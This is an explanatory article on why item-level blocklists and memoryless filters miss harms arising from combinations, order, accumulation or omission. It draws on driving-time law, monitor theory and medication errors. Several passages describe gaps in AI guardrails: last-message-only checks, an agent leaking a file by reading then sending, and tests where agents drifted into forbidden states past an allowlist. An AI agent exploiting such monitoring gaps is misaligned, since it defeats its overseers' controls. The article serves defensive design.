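# Why item-level blocklists miss safety properties of a whole output

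## What an item-level blocklist checks

A blocklist is a list of items that a computer system refuses to let through. Email services keep lists of known spam senders, antivirus programs keep lists of known malicious files, and companies that run chatbots keep lists of words the chatbot must not print. The software compares each sender, file or word with the list and blocks any match. This works well when a single item is harmful on its own, but it can miss harm that comes from a combination of items. Two medicines, for example, can each be safe alone but dangerous together. Similarly, an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with software tools, may have permission to read a private file and to send email. It may leak the file by doing one after the other, and a filter that checks each action separately would not stop it.

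The *output* is the complete thing being checked: a text, a plan, a schedule, a conversation or everything an agent did in one run. An *item* is the unit a filter checks at one time, such as a word, a drug order, a message or a single use of a tool. An *item-level blocklist* uses a set B of items that are forbidden on their own, and rejects an output with items x₁, x₂, …, xₙ exactly when at least one xᵢ belongs to B. Safety is often a *whole-output property*, which means it depends on how the items relate rather than on any single item. A filter's *view* is the part of the output it receives when it decides.

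### What goes in and what comes out

*Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a blacklist, the older name for a blocklist, as a list of "discrete entities" already linked to malicious activity. An entity can be an email address, a network port or a program. Each entry covers a single entity, so the list cannot include a condition such as "this address, but only after that file".

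Amazon Bedrock, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses to rent out language models, includes a typical blocklist for text. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, a customer can enter up to 10,000 words or phrases of up to three words each, and the filter looks for exact matches in the user's message and the model's reply. AWS also supplies a ready-made list of profanities. Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI* describes a similar list with entries of up to 1,000 characters. Those entries can also be regular expressions, which are patterns that match a set of strings, such as anything formatted like a card number.

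According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a reply that passes reaches the application unchanged. If the user's message fails, the system returns the customer's preset refusal instead of an answer. If the model's reply fails, the system replaces it with the refusal or, where the problem is sensitive information, masks that part. A customer can also set the word filter to only report a match.

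### Why so many systems use them

Cost is one reason to use a blocklist. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists word filters and regular-expression filters as free. Content filters, which run a trained model over the text, cost about €0.26 per 1,000 text units of up to 1,000 characters each. At that list price, a service with a hundred million short messages a day would pay roughly €26,000 a day to check each message once.

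Matching is also fast. A computer can look up a word in a stored list almost instantly, even if the list is long, whereas a classifier (a model trained to sort texts into categories such as harmful and harmless) has to process the whole text. A sample record in AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* shows 240 milliseconds for checking one short request against a banned topic, a delay that a user might notice. This figure is from a documentation example, not a benchmark.

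Blocklists are also easier to audit than trained filters. Anyone can read the list, and every refusal can be traced to one entry that a person can defend or delete. A customer's own word list changes only when the customer edits it. AWS, by contrast, updates the models behind its trained filters from time to time, applies the updates automatically, and advises customers to keep testing.

A blocklist is hard to improve on when a single item is harmful in any context, such as a leaked password or a known piece of malware. If the item appears in the same form as its entry on the list, an exact match will always catch it, whereas a trained model might miss it.

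China's recommended national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect in November 2025. According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), it sets a minimum of 10,000 entries for a keyword library, which is also the maximum that AWS's custom filter can hold.

### "Item-level" describes the view

An allowlist reverses a blocklist by permitting known good items and blocking everything else. Sedgewick and colleagues judge that allowlists can be significantly more effective than conventional antivirus software against malware that nobody has catalogued yet. But an allowlist is still an item-level check. The software looks up each program separately, so it does not stop two programs on the list from doing damage together.

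A trained classifier that reads one message at a time has the same limit, even though it may handle paraphrase, irony and a dozen languages. Whether any filter is item-level depends on what is treated as the whole. This classifier is a whole-output filter for a single message, since it weighs all the words together, but an item-level filter for a conversation, since it checks each message without reading the earlier ones.

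Developers often choose to have only part of a conversation checked. AWS lets them mark the part that a guardrail (its name for a set of filters) should assess, and suggests using this to check only the most recent message. In one sample record, the guardrail assessed 39 of the 72 characters it could have read. Strands Agents' *BedrockGuardrailConfig*, a reference page for a toolkit for building agents, documents a setting that does the marking automatically. The setting is off by default, and its stated benefits are better performance and lower cost in long conversations.

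Sometimes a filter's narrow scope looks more like an oversight. In *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, a bug report on the AI module of Drupal (a system for building websites), abhisekmazumdar described two filters, one that matches patterns and one that keeps the conversation to a topic. Both receive the full chat history but inspect only its final message.

A simpler filter can even check more of the text than a more sophisticated one. In another of AWS's examples, a check on whether an answer fits its source covers only the text the developer marked, while a word filter set to block "background" still catches that word in the unmarked text.

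### A lorry driver's fortnight

European driving-time law is a harmless example of what a narrow view misses, and it is easy to check by hand. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2006) limits drivers of lorries above 3.5 tonnes to nine hours of driving a day, 56 hours a week and 90 hours in any two consecutive weeks. It also requires a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving. *Regulation (EU) 2020/1054* (2020) changed parts of the rules on rest but did not change those three limits. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1258* (2024) changed the rules on breaks and rests only for occasional passenger transport.

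Take a driver who starts at 06:00 from Monday to Saturday, drives for four and a half hours, takes the break, drives for another four and a half and stops at 15:45. Six such days make 54 hours, two under the weekly cap. The driver then works the same week again. Every day passes and each week passes, but the fortnight comes to 108 hours, 18 over the cap, and the roster is illegal. (The rests are in order. The first weekend gives a little over 38 hours off, which the law accepts as a reduced weekly rest if the driver makes up the shortfall later. The second must be a full 45 hours, so the driver cannot start again before 12:45 on the Monday.)

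This kind of harm is *accumulation*, in which acceptable items add up to an unacceptable total. The driver reaches exactly 90 hours on the second Thursday, so the Friday shift breaks the law even though it is identical to Thursday's. Dropping any two of the twelve days would bring the roster back to a legal 90 hours, so there is no reason to put any particular day on a list of forbidden days.

*Order* is harm that comes from the sequence. Suppose the driver works from 12:15 to 22:00 on Monday and from 05:00 to 14:45 on Tuesday. Each shift is legal on its own, but the driver gets only seven hours of rest between them, and the law requires at least nine, even for a reduced rest period. If the driver works the early shift on Monday and the late one on Tuesday instead, the gap is twenty-one and a half hours.

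The law's rule on breaks is a clearer example. A driver may split the 45-minute break in two, but the first part must be at least 15 minutes and the second at least 30. A 30-minute break followed by a 15-minute one does not count, even though the total is the same. The European Union wrote the rule this way because the previous law let companies schedule breaks so that drivers went too long without a full one.

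In *omission*, the harm comes from something missing, so a blocklist has nothing to match. Suppose the driver works fourteen days in a row, driving only six hours a day. The total of 84 hours is under the fortnightly cap, each week is far below 56 hours, and every nightly rest is long enough. The roster is still illegal because a weekly rest of at least 24 hours must begin within six days of the last one, and this driver never gets one.

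*Combination* is harm from items that are unsafe together, whatever their order or total. Suppose a haulier permits a tall load, which is safe on the motorway, and a route under a low bridge, which is safe for a flat trailer. A dispatcher who checks the load and the route against separate lists approves both, and the lorry hits the bridge.

The four kinds sometimes overlap. A ten-hour driving day is legal twice in a week but illegal the third time, so its legality depends on the other days in that week. The kinds are still worth separating because a filter needs different information for each: a running total for accumulation, the sequence for order, a list of what should be present for omission, and both items at once for combination. Medication orders and agents' runs go wrong in the same four ways, with more at stake.

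Under an older European directive, roadside checks covered only daily driving time, daily rests and breaks, so inspectors could not check whether a driver had exceeded the two-week driving limit. The preamble to the 2006 law concludes that this limit "cannot be enforced" unless roadside checks cover the full two weeks. The European Union therefore wanted inspectors to be able to look back over 28 days using the tachograph, the device in the cab that records driving time. In 2020 it doubled that period to 56 days, and the Norwegian Public Roads Administration's *New requirements applying to tachographs* gives 31 December 2024 as the date from which drivers must be able to show a 56-day record. The two-week limit stayed at 90 hours throughout these changes.

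*EU rules for working in road transport* lists a separate limit on working time, which includes loading and paperwork, of an average of 48 hours a week over four months. Even 56 days of records cannot establish a four-month average, but the employer has to keep the records for at least a year, and an inspector can ask the employer for them. Similarly, a driver with two employers may have a legal roster at each company but exceed the limit in total. The law therefore requires the driver to give each employer enough information to comply.

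### Misses and false alarms

A filter can miss a harmful output, as the day-by-day check misses the 108-hour fortnight, or it can block a harmless one. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless outputs that a filter flags. People who run filters hear about false positives quickly because customers complain. One customer reported on Microsoft's support forum that its bots had stopped processing valid customer details. Varshney (2025), a forum moderator, replied that the default content filters "can sometimes block legitimate inputs", especially when a text contains personal information. We can't tell from one support case how often this happens, but it illustrates the harm a false positive can do.

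When the inspector's view is fixed, a designer can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. An inspector who sees one week at a time can enforce the 90-hour fortnightly cap by rejecting every week above 45 hours. This catches every illegal total, but it also rejects a driver who works 54 hours one week and 36 the next, which is legal because the total is exactly 90. An inspector who sees only single days would need a stricter limit. With six driving days a week, it would be seven and a half hours a day, which would rule out the ordinary nine-hour day.

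Checking both weeks together removes those false alarms, because the hours can be added up. But someone has to make and store the record, and the check takes longer. It can also leave other false alarms. Since 2020, a driver in exceptional circumstances may exceed the daily and weekly limits by up to an hour to get home for the weekly rest, provided that this does not endanger road safety and the driver notes the reason by hand. Software that reads only the recorded hours would flag that driver because it doesn't read the note.

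## What a check without memory can and cannot enforce

A list of forbidden days could not have caught the lorry driver's illegal fortnight, and a proof of a few lines shows that item-level blocklists in general have this problem. The remedy is to give the check memory. Computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly how much memory enforcing different rules requires, and which rules no amount of memory can enforce.

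A *monitor* is a separate system that checks an output as it is produced and can flag or stop it. Its *state* is the information it keeps about earlier items and uses to check the next one. A *memoryless check* has no state, so it gives the same result for an item regardless of what came before it. Item-level blocklists, allowlists, and classifiers that process one message at a time are all memoryless checks.

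### The proof

If every item in an unsafe sequence x₁x₂…xₙ also occurs in some safe sequence, possibly a different one for each item, then any blocklist B makes at least one mistake. If B contains one of the items, say xₖ, the filter rejects the unsafe sequence but also rejects a safe sequence that contains xₖ. If B contains none of the items, the filter lets the unsafe sequence through.

A blocklist can enforce a rule without error exactly when every unsafe output contains at least one item that no safe output contains. A rule against leaking a password meets this condition, since no safe output contains the password. A rule against recommending two medicines that are dangerous together does not, as long as each is safe alone for some patients. For any rule that fails the condition, the designer can avoid all false alarms by listing only items that never occur in a safe output, but the filter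 will then miss some unsafe outputs. Adding any other item to the list blocks at least one safe output.

Replacing the list with a trained classifier doesn't change much if the classifier scores one item at a time. Suppose its probability of flagging an item depends on that item alone, and it flags any given safe output with probability at most ε. Each of the n items in the unsafe sequence occurs in some safe output, so the classifier flags each item with probability at most ε and the whole sequence with probability at most nε. If the false alarm limit is 1%, it flags an unsafe pair of items at most 2% of the time. The bound gets weaker as sequences get longer.

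Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies a standard statistical result to the filters that guard AI agents. For a single decision, the information available to the filter determines the lowest false-alarm rate that any rule or combination of models can reach at a given rate of misses. Extra information, such as a record of earlier items, can lower that minimum but never raise it. The result assumes that the filter's own decisions don't change what it is shown.

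In tests reported in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a memoryless allowlist let agents reach a forbidden state in 33 of 48 cases where the agent had drifted. The cases came from a controlled set with sequence rules written into it, so the result shows that the failure happens but not how common it is in ordinary use.

### Stopping a run before it goes wrong

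Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and can stop the program, but has no information about the future or about other runs. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work this way. He found that any rule such a monitor enforces must meet three conditions:

- The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
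- If a partial run breaks the rule, so does every continuation of it. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a bad partial run continue in the hope that later steps will put it right.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

A rule meets the *finite-prefix condition* if, for every run σ that breaks it, there is some step i such that no continuation of the first i steps of σ obeys the rule. Computer scientists call such a rule a "safety property", which is narrower than safety in the everyday sense. "The program never opens this file" meets the condition, because once the program opens the file, nothing it does later can undo the violation. "The program eventually replies" does not, because however long the program has been silent, it could still reply.

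Schneider's best-known example is the rule "no Send after FileRead", which he enforces with a two-state machine. The machine starts in the state "no file read yet", which allows every step, including a Send. Only a FileRead moves it to the second state, "file read". That state has a transition for every step except Send, so the monitor stops the program if it attempts one.

The machine lets a program send a message and then read a file, but if a program reads a file and then tries to send a message, the machine stops it before the message leaves. Both runs consist of the same two items, so a blocklist must accept both or reject both. If the list contains Send, it blocks programs that have never read a file. If it contains FileRead, it blocks programs that never send anything. If it contains neither, it allows the leak. The machine avoids all three outcomes by using one bit of memory to record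 whether the program has read a file, so it can allow Send before a read and block it afterward.

Designers can also combine small machines like this one to enforce large policies. Schneider shows that several monitors running side by side enforce all their rules, since a run continues only if every monitor accepts the next step.

### A ladder of memory

Schneider put no limit on how much a monitor could remember. In *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, Fong (2004) classified rules by the information a monitor needs to enforce them. Monitors at the lowest level have a single state, so they remember nothing and grant or refuse a given action the same way every time. Monitors at the next level remember which actions have happened, but not their order or how often each occurred. Monitors at the top level keep the full history. Fong proved that each level can enforce rules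 that the one below it cannot.

His proofs rely on the principle that if two histories leave a monitor in the same state, the monitor must treat any continuation the same way after both. To show that a memory is too small, it is enough to find two histories that lead to the same state and a continuation that is safe after one and unsafe after the other.

A monitor that records only the set of past events can enforce many real rules. Under the Chinese Wall policy, a consultant who has seen one company's files may not open those of a competitor. Another rule treats a program as a web browser once it has opened a network connection, and from then on denies it access to the user's files. Both rules depend only on whether something has happened. The rule "no Send after FileRead" is about order, but the set is still enough because the monitor checks it at the moment of sending, when any FileRead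 already in the set must have come earlier.

A monitor that stores only the set of past actions fails when its verdict on the next action depends on the order of two earlier ones. Fong's example has four actions and permits only the sequences abcd and badc, along with their beginnings. The monitor stores {a, b} after both ab and ba, so it has to treat them the same way. It has to permit c next, or abcd would be impossible, and it has to permit d, or badc would be impossible. So it also permits d after ab. It then stores {a, b, d}, the same set as after bad, where it has to permit c. The monitor therefore accepts abdc, which the rule forbids.

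The European rule on split breaks has the same structure. A lorry driver may legally drive for two hours, take a 15-minute break, drive for two and a half hours, take a 30-minute break and set off again. If the driver swaps the two breaks, setting off again is illegal. A monitor that records which breaks and drives have taken place, but not their order, holds the same set in both cases.

What a check can enforce depends on which histories its memory distinguishes, as well as on the memory's size. With four actions there are sixteen possible sets, but a machine with only eight states can enforce Fong's rule if those states separate the right histories. For the same reason, his classification does not rank every kind of check in a single order. Fong also looked at stack inspection, a method used in Java that remembers which procedures are running and forgets each one when it finishes. It can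 enforce "no b while a is running", which a set cannot, because the set still contains a after a has finished and does not show whether a has started again. But stack inspection cannot enforce "no b once a has ever run", which a set can.

Letting a monitor delete actions from its set helps in some cases, but Fong proved that no deletion rule makes up for not recording the order of actions. With two kinds of action, there are eight possible sequences of length three but only four possible sets. At least two sequences must therefore leave the monitor with the same set, so it cannot enforce a policy that treats all eight differently.

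### Windows and counters

Many practical filters keep only the last few items in memory. A windowed check looks at each group of k neighbouring items and rejects the output if any group is on a forbidden list. In the simplest version, k is two and the check also tests whether the first and last items are acceptable. Mathematicians call the set of sequences that pass this version a *local language*.

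A windowed check is a blocklist whose items are groups, so the earlier proof applies to it. Let k be three, and suppose an agent reads a private file, looks up a date, opens a calendar and sends a message. The check sees the groups "read, look up, open" and "look up, open, send", but the first also occurs when an agent reads a file and sends nothing, and the second when an agent has read no file. A list that includes either group therefore blocks a safe output, and a list that includes neither misses the unsafe one. A wider window doesn't solve the problem, because there is no limit on how much unrelated work can come between reading and sending.

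A wide enough window can fully enforce any rule that covers a fixed number of consecutive items. The minimum rest between two shifts, for example, depends only on neighbouring shifts. The 90-hour driving limit applies to any two consecutive weeks, so if each item is a week's total, a window of two enforces it exactly.

Windows can also enforce some rules that sets cannot. For example, the rule "b must not come directly after a" permits acb and forbids cab. A monitor that remembers a set cannot distinguish them, because it holds {a, c} just before the b in both cases. A window of two detects the forbidden pair as soon as it appears. In *Statistical Relational Learning With Unconventional String Models*, Vu, Zehfroosh and colleagues (2018) describe a similar trade-off in the logic needed to write such rules. If the description of a sequence records which item comes immediately next, rules about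 neighbours are simpler to state than rules about distant items. If it records which item comes earlier, certain long-distance rules are simpler to state than rules about neighbours.

A monitor that remembers only the set of past actions can enforce "at most once" but not "at most twice", because the set shows whether an action has happened, not how many times. A rule that permits at most n occurrences needs exactly n + 1 states. If i is less than j and neither is more than n, another n − i occurrences are acceptable after i, but after j they would bring the total to n + j − i, which is over the limit. The monitor must therefore be in a different state after each of the counts 0, 1, 2, …, n. A counter with those n + 1 values is also enough, since the monitor can refuse the next occurrence after n.

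A count of driving minutes up to 90 hours has 5,401 possible values, so storing it takes only 13 bits. But a limit over consecutive weeks needs more than one running total. Two drivers may each have driven 50 hours over two weeks. The one who drove 40 hours and then 10 may drive the full weekly maximum of 56 hours in the third week, while the one who drove 10 and then 40 may drive only 50. The monitor therefore has to store the latest week's total separately.

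A check without a counter cannot detect repetition. In an experiment in *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), an agent requested the same resource ten times in a row, and a version of the control system with its memory switched off approved all ten requests.

Ray's example of a counting rule is a payment assistant that must not send any recipient more than a set amount per day. Enforcing this rule requires a counter for each recipient and day, because a memory that can only store and compare values cannot add them up. Other rules depend on particular values the agent comes across. *Sapien* (2026) describes an agent whose task is to refund whoever sent the user money last week. The agent should be able to pay only a sender and an amount it has found in the transaction list, so the monitor has to store names and amounts.

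Schneider gives an artificial rule that no fixed amount of memory can enforce. At every step, a variable must equal the sum of all its previous values, and that sum can grow forever. He expected real security policies to need only modest storage, which is true of spending caps and rate limits. More flexible memory can also make policies harder to analyze. Ray shows that if a policy can use two counters that go down as well as up, no general procedure can determine whether the policy is trivial. Such a procedure does exist for a restricted class of policies whose counters only go up, and this class includes spending caps.

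### Missing items and held-back actions

Omission does not fit the finite-prefix condition, because a missing item can still appear until the output ends. Suppose every set of instructions for a medicine must include a warning. Every output starts without one, so a monitor that rejected unfinished outputs for lacking a warning would reject all of them, including those that would have gone on to include it. The monitor has to wait until the output ends, and the check then needs only one bit for each required item, to record whether that item has appeared.

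Schneider makes the same point about a shop. Once a seller has taken a payment, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything other than delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller may simply stop.

A deadline lets a monitor detect an omission partway through. "Every request gets an answer eventually" breaks the finite-prefix condition, but "every request gets an answer within a minute" meets it, because the violation is complete once the minute is over. The monitor may still be unable to prevent the violation. Schneider observes that a monitor can stop a program but not the clock, so halting the program does not produce an answer in time. If the deadline is a number of program steps, the monitor can prevent the violation by stopping the program before the last step. The lorry driver's weekly rest is easier to enforce, because making the driver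 stop in time starts the rest.

*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) builds a monitor of this kind to run inside an operating system's kernel. The monitor keeps a permanent record in memory of which conditions have ever been true. It also tracks obligations that have deadlines, with a flag for each type of obligation to mark a violation. If the maximum number of pending obligations is fixed, the monitor's size grows in proportion to the length of the rule and the number of past conditions the rule refers to.

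In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) confirmed that a monitor limited to accepting an action or halting the program can enforce only rules that meet the finite-prefix condition. They then studied *edit automata*, monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own.

A monitor can enforce some rules by holding actions back. For example, a rule might require any program that takes an action to eventually perform an audit. The monitor intercepts each action and lets the program continue as if the action had taken effect. When the program performs the audit, the monitor releases the whole sequence. If the program never performs it, none of the actions takes effect. The output therefore always obeys the rule, and a program that already obeys it gets the same result as it would without the monitor. Databases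 handle transactions in much the same way.

Holding back actions works when an acceptable run keeps returning to points where everything so far follows the rule, because the monitor can then release what it holds. Ligatti and colleagues give an example where this fails. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens, and it always opens the next file before closing the last one. Each file gets closed, but at least one is always open, so the monitor can never safely release everything.

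Some actions cannot be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, let the program read the reply, and then decide that the email should never have gone out. Ray gives the example of a rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation. A monitor can easily enforce this rule if it can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but not if it must allow or block each irreversible action immediately. If it lets the payment through, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it also blocks customers who would have confirmed. Software can hold back a chatbot's finished reply for a final check if the user is willing to wait, but it cannot hold back an email when an agent needs the answer to continue.

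### When one run is not enough

Even a monitor with a complete record of one run cannot, in general, determine whether that run has leaked a secret. Suppose a program holds a secret bit whose value is 1, and it prints 1. The program has leaked the bit if it prints whatever the secret is, but not if it always prints 1. The two runs look identical, and the programs' outputs would differ only if the secret were 0.

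*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a rule about a system's whole set of possible runs. One example is *noninterference*, which requires that the actions of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users observe. To check a run against this rule, one has to remove those actions and determine whether the system would still have produced the same public results. The run itself doesn't contain that information. A requirement that average response time be under a second can be checked one run at a time if it applies to each run's average, but not if it applies to the average over all runs, because one slow run may then be acceptable if the others are fast.

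Monitors that aim to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule that they can check, such as "No Send after FileRead". If the program cannot send anything after reading a file, it cannot send the contents. But the rule also stops a program that reads a recipe and then emails a birthday greeting. A monitor that remembered more of the run could enforce a more precise rule with fewer false alarms of this kind, but the rule still would not be an exact test for leaks.

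Blocking more runs can even create a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that unpredictably prints 0, 1 or the secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the rule that they must not depend on the secret. But blocking every run except those in which the system prints the secret makes the output reveal it. By contrast, blocking more runs never breaks a rule that a stop-only monitor can enforce.

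### What the labels carry

All these results depend on what counts as an item. Fong warns that a weak monitor becomes much stronger if each action arrives with extra context. If every action carries its position in the sequence, ab becomes the set {(a, 1), (b, 2)} and ba becomes {(b, 1), (a, 2)}. The sets now differ, and a monitor that remembers only a set can enforce anything that a monitor with the full history could. Comparisons between types of memory are therefore fair only if they use the same items.

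A blocklist still fails if each item includes its position number. "Send, at step 2" is safe if step 1 opened a calendar and unsafe if step 1 read a private file, so the original proof still applies. A more informative label does help. If another component marks a message as "send, after reading a private file", a blocklist with that single entry catches every such message. The system still needs the same memory, but that memory is now in the component that writes the label. A blocklist could enforce the fortnightly driving limit in the same way if every shift came with an up-to-date total of the hours driven.

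The labels also have to be complete. Schneider notes that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that his two-state machine enforces the intended rule only if the definition of Send covers all of them.

For items that carry no such context, the table below gives the smallest number of states a monitor needs to enforce one rule of each kind, not counting the state in which it rejects the output.

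| Kind of harm | Example rule | Least memory |
|---|---|---|
| Single forbidden item | Never a | None (one state) |
| Combination | Never both a and b | Which of the two has occurred (three states) |
| Order, at any distance | No b once a has occurred | Whether a has occurred (two states) |
| Order, neighbouring items | No b directly after a | Whether the last item was a (two states) |
| Order among past items | Only abcd or badc | The order of earlier items (eight states) |
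| Accumulation | At most n occurrences of a | A counter (n + 1 states) |
| Omission, judged at the end | The output must contain a | Whether a has occurred (two states), and a signal that the output is complete |
| Omission, with a deadline | a must occur within the first d items | Whether a has occurred and, if not, how many items have passed (d + 1 states) |
| Information flow | Public results must not depend on secrets | No memory of a single run is enough |

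## Dosing schedules: totals, intervals and combinations

Hospital prescribing software uses both single-item checks and checks that need a record of other items, and American hospitals have tested both kinds for years. A doctor enters a drug, amount, route (such as by mouth or into a vein) and frequency. The software, known as computerized order entry, compares the order with the patient's electronic record and a set of rules, and can show a warning or refuse the order. Most hospitals buy the rules from a specialist company as a *medication knowledge base*.

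### What each check needs to know

*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) divides the checks into basic and advanced. The basic checks cover allergies, route, the size of a single dose, interactions between drugs, and duplicate therapy (two drugs that do the same job). The advanced checks cover the total daily dose, the patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory results, and accompanying orders that a doctor may have left out. This division differs from the one between item-level and relational checks. For example, an interaction check counts as basic, even though it detects harm from a combination of drugs.

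The software can check allergy, route and single dose without looking at any other order. It looks up which routes are acceptable for the drug and compares the single dose with a limit. The allergy check is a blocklist for one patient, since it rejects any drug that matches the patient's recorded allergies.

The other checks need more data. To find a daily total, the software multiplies the amount by the number of doses a day and adds any other order that contains the same ingredient. To find duplicates, it needs a list of the patient's current medicines and a grouping of drugs by what they do, because two drugs with different names may belong to the same class. An interaction check needs the same list and a table of dangerous pairs. A patient on ten medicines has 45 pairs to check, and an eleventh medicine adds ten more. An age check needs only a date of birth, but a laboratory check needs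 recent results, such as a measure of kidney function, and a rule for adjusting the dose to them.

A diagnosis check needs the patient's illnesses in coded form, and those codes are often missing or out of date. According to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026), most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status accurate in the coded list, so warnings about drugs that harm a fetus may not appear. The list of current medicines can also have gaps, for instance when another pharmacy supplied one of them.

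### A weekly medicine taken every day

Methotrexate is a cancer drug that doctors also prescribe for rheumatoid arthritis and psoriasis, in low doses taken once a week. Few medicines are taken weekly, so patients and professionals easily mistake it for a daily one.

Suppose a doctor means to prescribe 10 mg once a week but writes 10 mg once a day. The drug, tablets, route and single dose are all correct, but after a week the patient has taken 70 mg instead of 10 mg. A check on single doses cannot detect the error because every dose is the right size. The first dose is what the doctor intended, and the harm comes from the accumulation of identical doses from the second day on.

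A blocklist that treats a whole order as one item could include "methotrexate, daily". That entry would catch this error but also block daily orders for cancer patients who need them. Patient Safety Solutions' *Methotrexate Again With a Twist* (2022) relays two recommendations from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American nonprofit: ordering software should default to a weekly schedule, and it should accept a daily order only after someone has entered and verified a suitable cancer diagnosis. The default matters because a doctor may pick the first menu entry with the right dose without noticing that its frequency is daily. The diagnosis lets the software distinguish the dangerous daily order from the legitimate one.

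Checking the doses a patient receives takes little memory. If each item is a day, a monitor needs seven states to enforce a one-week gap between doses. One state allows a dose, and the other six count down the days after a dose. A nurse with a dated record of injections could make the same check.

*Acute methotrexate toxicity in a patient with psoriasis* (Abouzahir, Belhouss and Benyaich, 2024) describes a woman in her forties who was prescribed a weekly methotrexate injection. After a mistake at the pharmacy, a nursing facility injected the weekly dose every day, and she died a few weeks later. An appeals court held the dermatologist responsible for not writing clear instructions.

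In the most detailed count of such errors, *Medication errors detected in non-traditional databases*, Perregaard, Aronson and colleagues (2015) searched four Danish registers for errors with low-dose methotrexate between 1999 and 2011. They found 173, of which 26 caused serious harm, including nine deaths. Daily use accounted for 53 of the errors, or 31%.

The 31% is a share of all the errors, not of the deaths. At least two of the nine deaths followed faulty or insufficient monitoring of the patient, which is a different problem. But Perregaard and colleagues found that the errors most likely to end in serious harm or death were hospital doctors' prescriptions for daily instead of weekly use. Abouzahir and colleagues later wrote that nearly two-thirds of the errors resulted in harm, but the original figure (109 of 173) also includes cases where harm could not be ruled out. The registers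 contain only reported errors, so they cannot be used to estimate how often prescriptions go wrong.

*A decade of Australian methotrexate dosing errors* found 22 deaths linked to methotrexate in coroners' records from 2000 to 2014, seven of them with documented daily dosing. One cause of daily dosing was pharmacists misfilling the boxes that sort a patient's tablets by day.

*Trends and variation in unsafe prescribing of methotrexate* (MacKenna, Curtis and colleagues, 2020) reports 21 poisoning deaths in England and Wales from 1993 to 2017 in which methotrexate was the only drug on the death certificate. The data do not show how the overdoses happened. British guidance recommends that doctors prescribe only the 2.5 mg tablet, so that nobody confuses it with the 10 mg one. This item-level rule is sensible, but a patient can still take the right tablets every day instead of once a week. Many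 practices also didn't follow the rule. In 2017, 1,689 of 7,349 English practices prescribed both strengths to the same patient.

The National Health Service also requires all prescribing and dispensing software to include alerts for oral methotrexate. An alert can be triggered by the drug's name or by its schedule. Brühwiler, Gresch and Schwappach (2023), in *Implementation status of safety measures to prevent errors with non-oncologic methotrexate*, asked head pharmacists in Switzerland what their software did. When a user selected methotrexate, 34% of community pharmacies got an alert that interrupted the work, and 46% got one that did not, for at least one methotrexate product. When a user entered a *daily* dose, 65 of 68 community pharmacies and 24 of 34 hospital pharmacies got no alert. An alert on the name also appears for every correct weekly prescription, so it does not help the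 pharmacist pick out a wrong one. About half of those invited replied, and pharmacists with an interest in safety may have been more likely to do so.

### The Dana-Farber overdoses

In November 1994 the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston gave two breast cancer patients four times the planned amount of a chemotherapy drug. One of them, *Boston Globe* health columnist Betsy Lehman, died on 3 December, and the other suffered severe heart damage. Time's *The Disturbing Case of the Cure That Killed the Patient* reported that a doctor had apparently written the total for the four-day treatment as the daily dose.

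The institute's summary of two inquiries confirms this. It appears in The Cancer Letter's *P-32 Ingestion At NCI Attracts Attention* (1995), an issue named for an unrelated lead story. Both women were in a trial of high-dose chemotherapy, and the trial's protocol set a dose for each day and a total for the four days. A doctor in specialist training ordered the four-day total for each day, so the order used a correct number from the protocol for the wrong period. The reviewers partly blamed the protocol's ambiguous outline of the treatment.

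The same pharmacist filled both orders, a second pharmacist reviewed each one, and seven nurses helped give the drugs. Some of the pharmacists and nurses thought the doses looked high but did not say so, because cancer trials often use higher doses than staff are used to. A data manager discovered the overdoses during a routine review on 8 February 1995, more than two months after Lehman's death.

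No pharmacy system at the time had dose limits, according to Dana-Farber's chief information officer, quoted in CIO's *Rx Files*, so software did not help. A general limit for the drug might not have been enough, because the correct doses in this trial were already unusually high. A check against the trial's own daily dose could have stopped the first order without a record of earlier ones. Methotrexate is harder to check this way, because no limit on a single dose can distinguish a weekly schedule from a daily one.

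In Oncology News International's *Dana-Farber Institutes New Drug Ordering Rules*, George Demetri, a physician at the institute, said that a chemotherapy order often has a single decision point and no later check, so one mistake can repeat over several days.

Dana-Farber added dose limits for every chemotherapy drug to its pharmacy software and had two pharmacists separately compare each order with the protocol. It later built an electronic ordering system. *Organizational Change in the Face of Highly Public Errors* (Conway and Weingart, 2005), written by two of the institute's officers, reports no deaths or serious injuries from chemotherapy errors in eight years of incident data covering more than 800,000 doses. The data come from the institute's internal reporting system, so they depend on staff noticing and reporting mistakes. The institute also changed its supervision, training and leadership,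 and the record does not separate the effect of the software from the effects of those changes.

### Testing hospitals with invented patients

The Leapfrog Group, an American organization backed by large employers, runs a yearly test of hospital ordering systems. A hospital enters invented patients into its live system, with their ages, diagnoses, allergies and laboratory results. A clinician then orders medicines for them and records whether the system warns about or blocks each order. Experts drew almost all the dangerous orders from real incidents in which patients were injured or died. The hospital has at most six hours to complete the test. Its score is the share of dangerous orders that its system catches.

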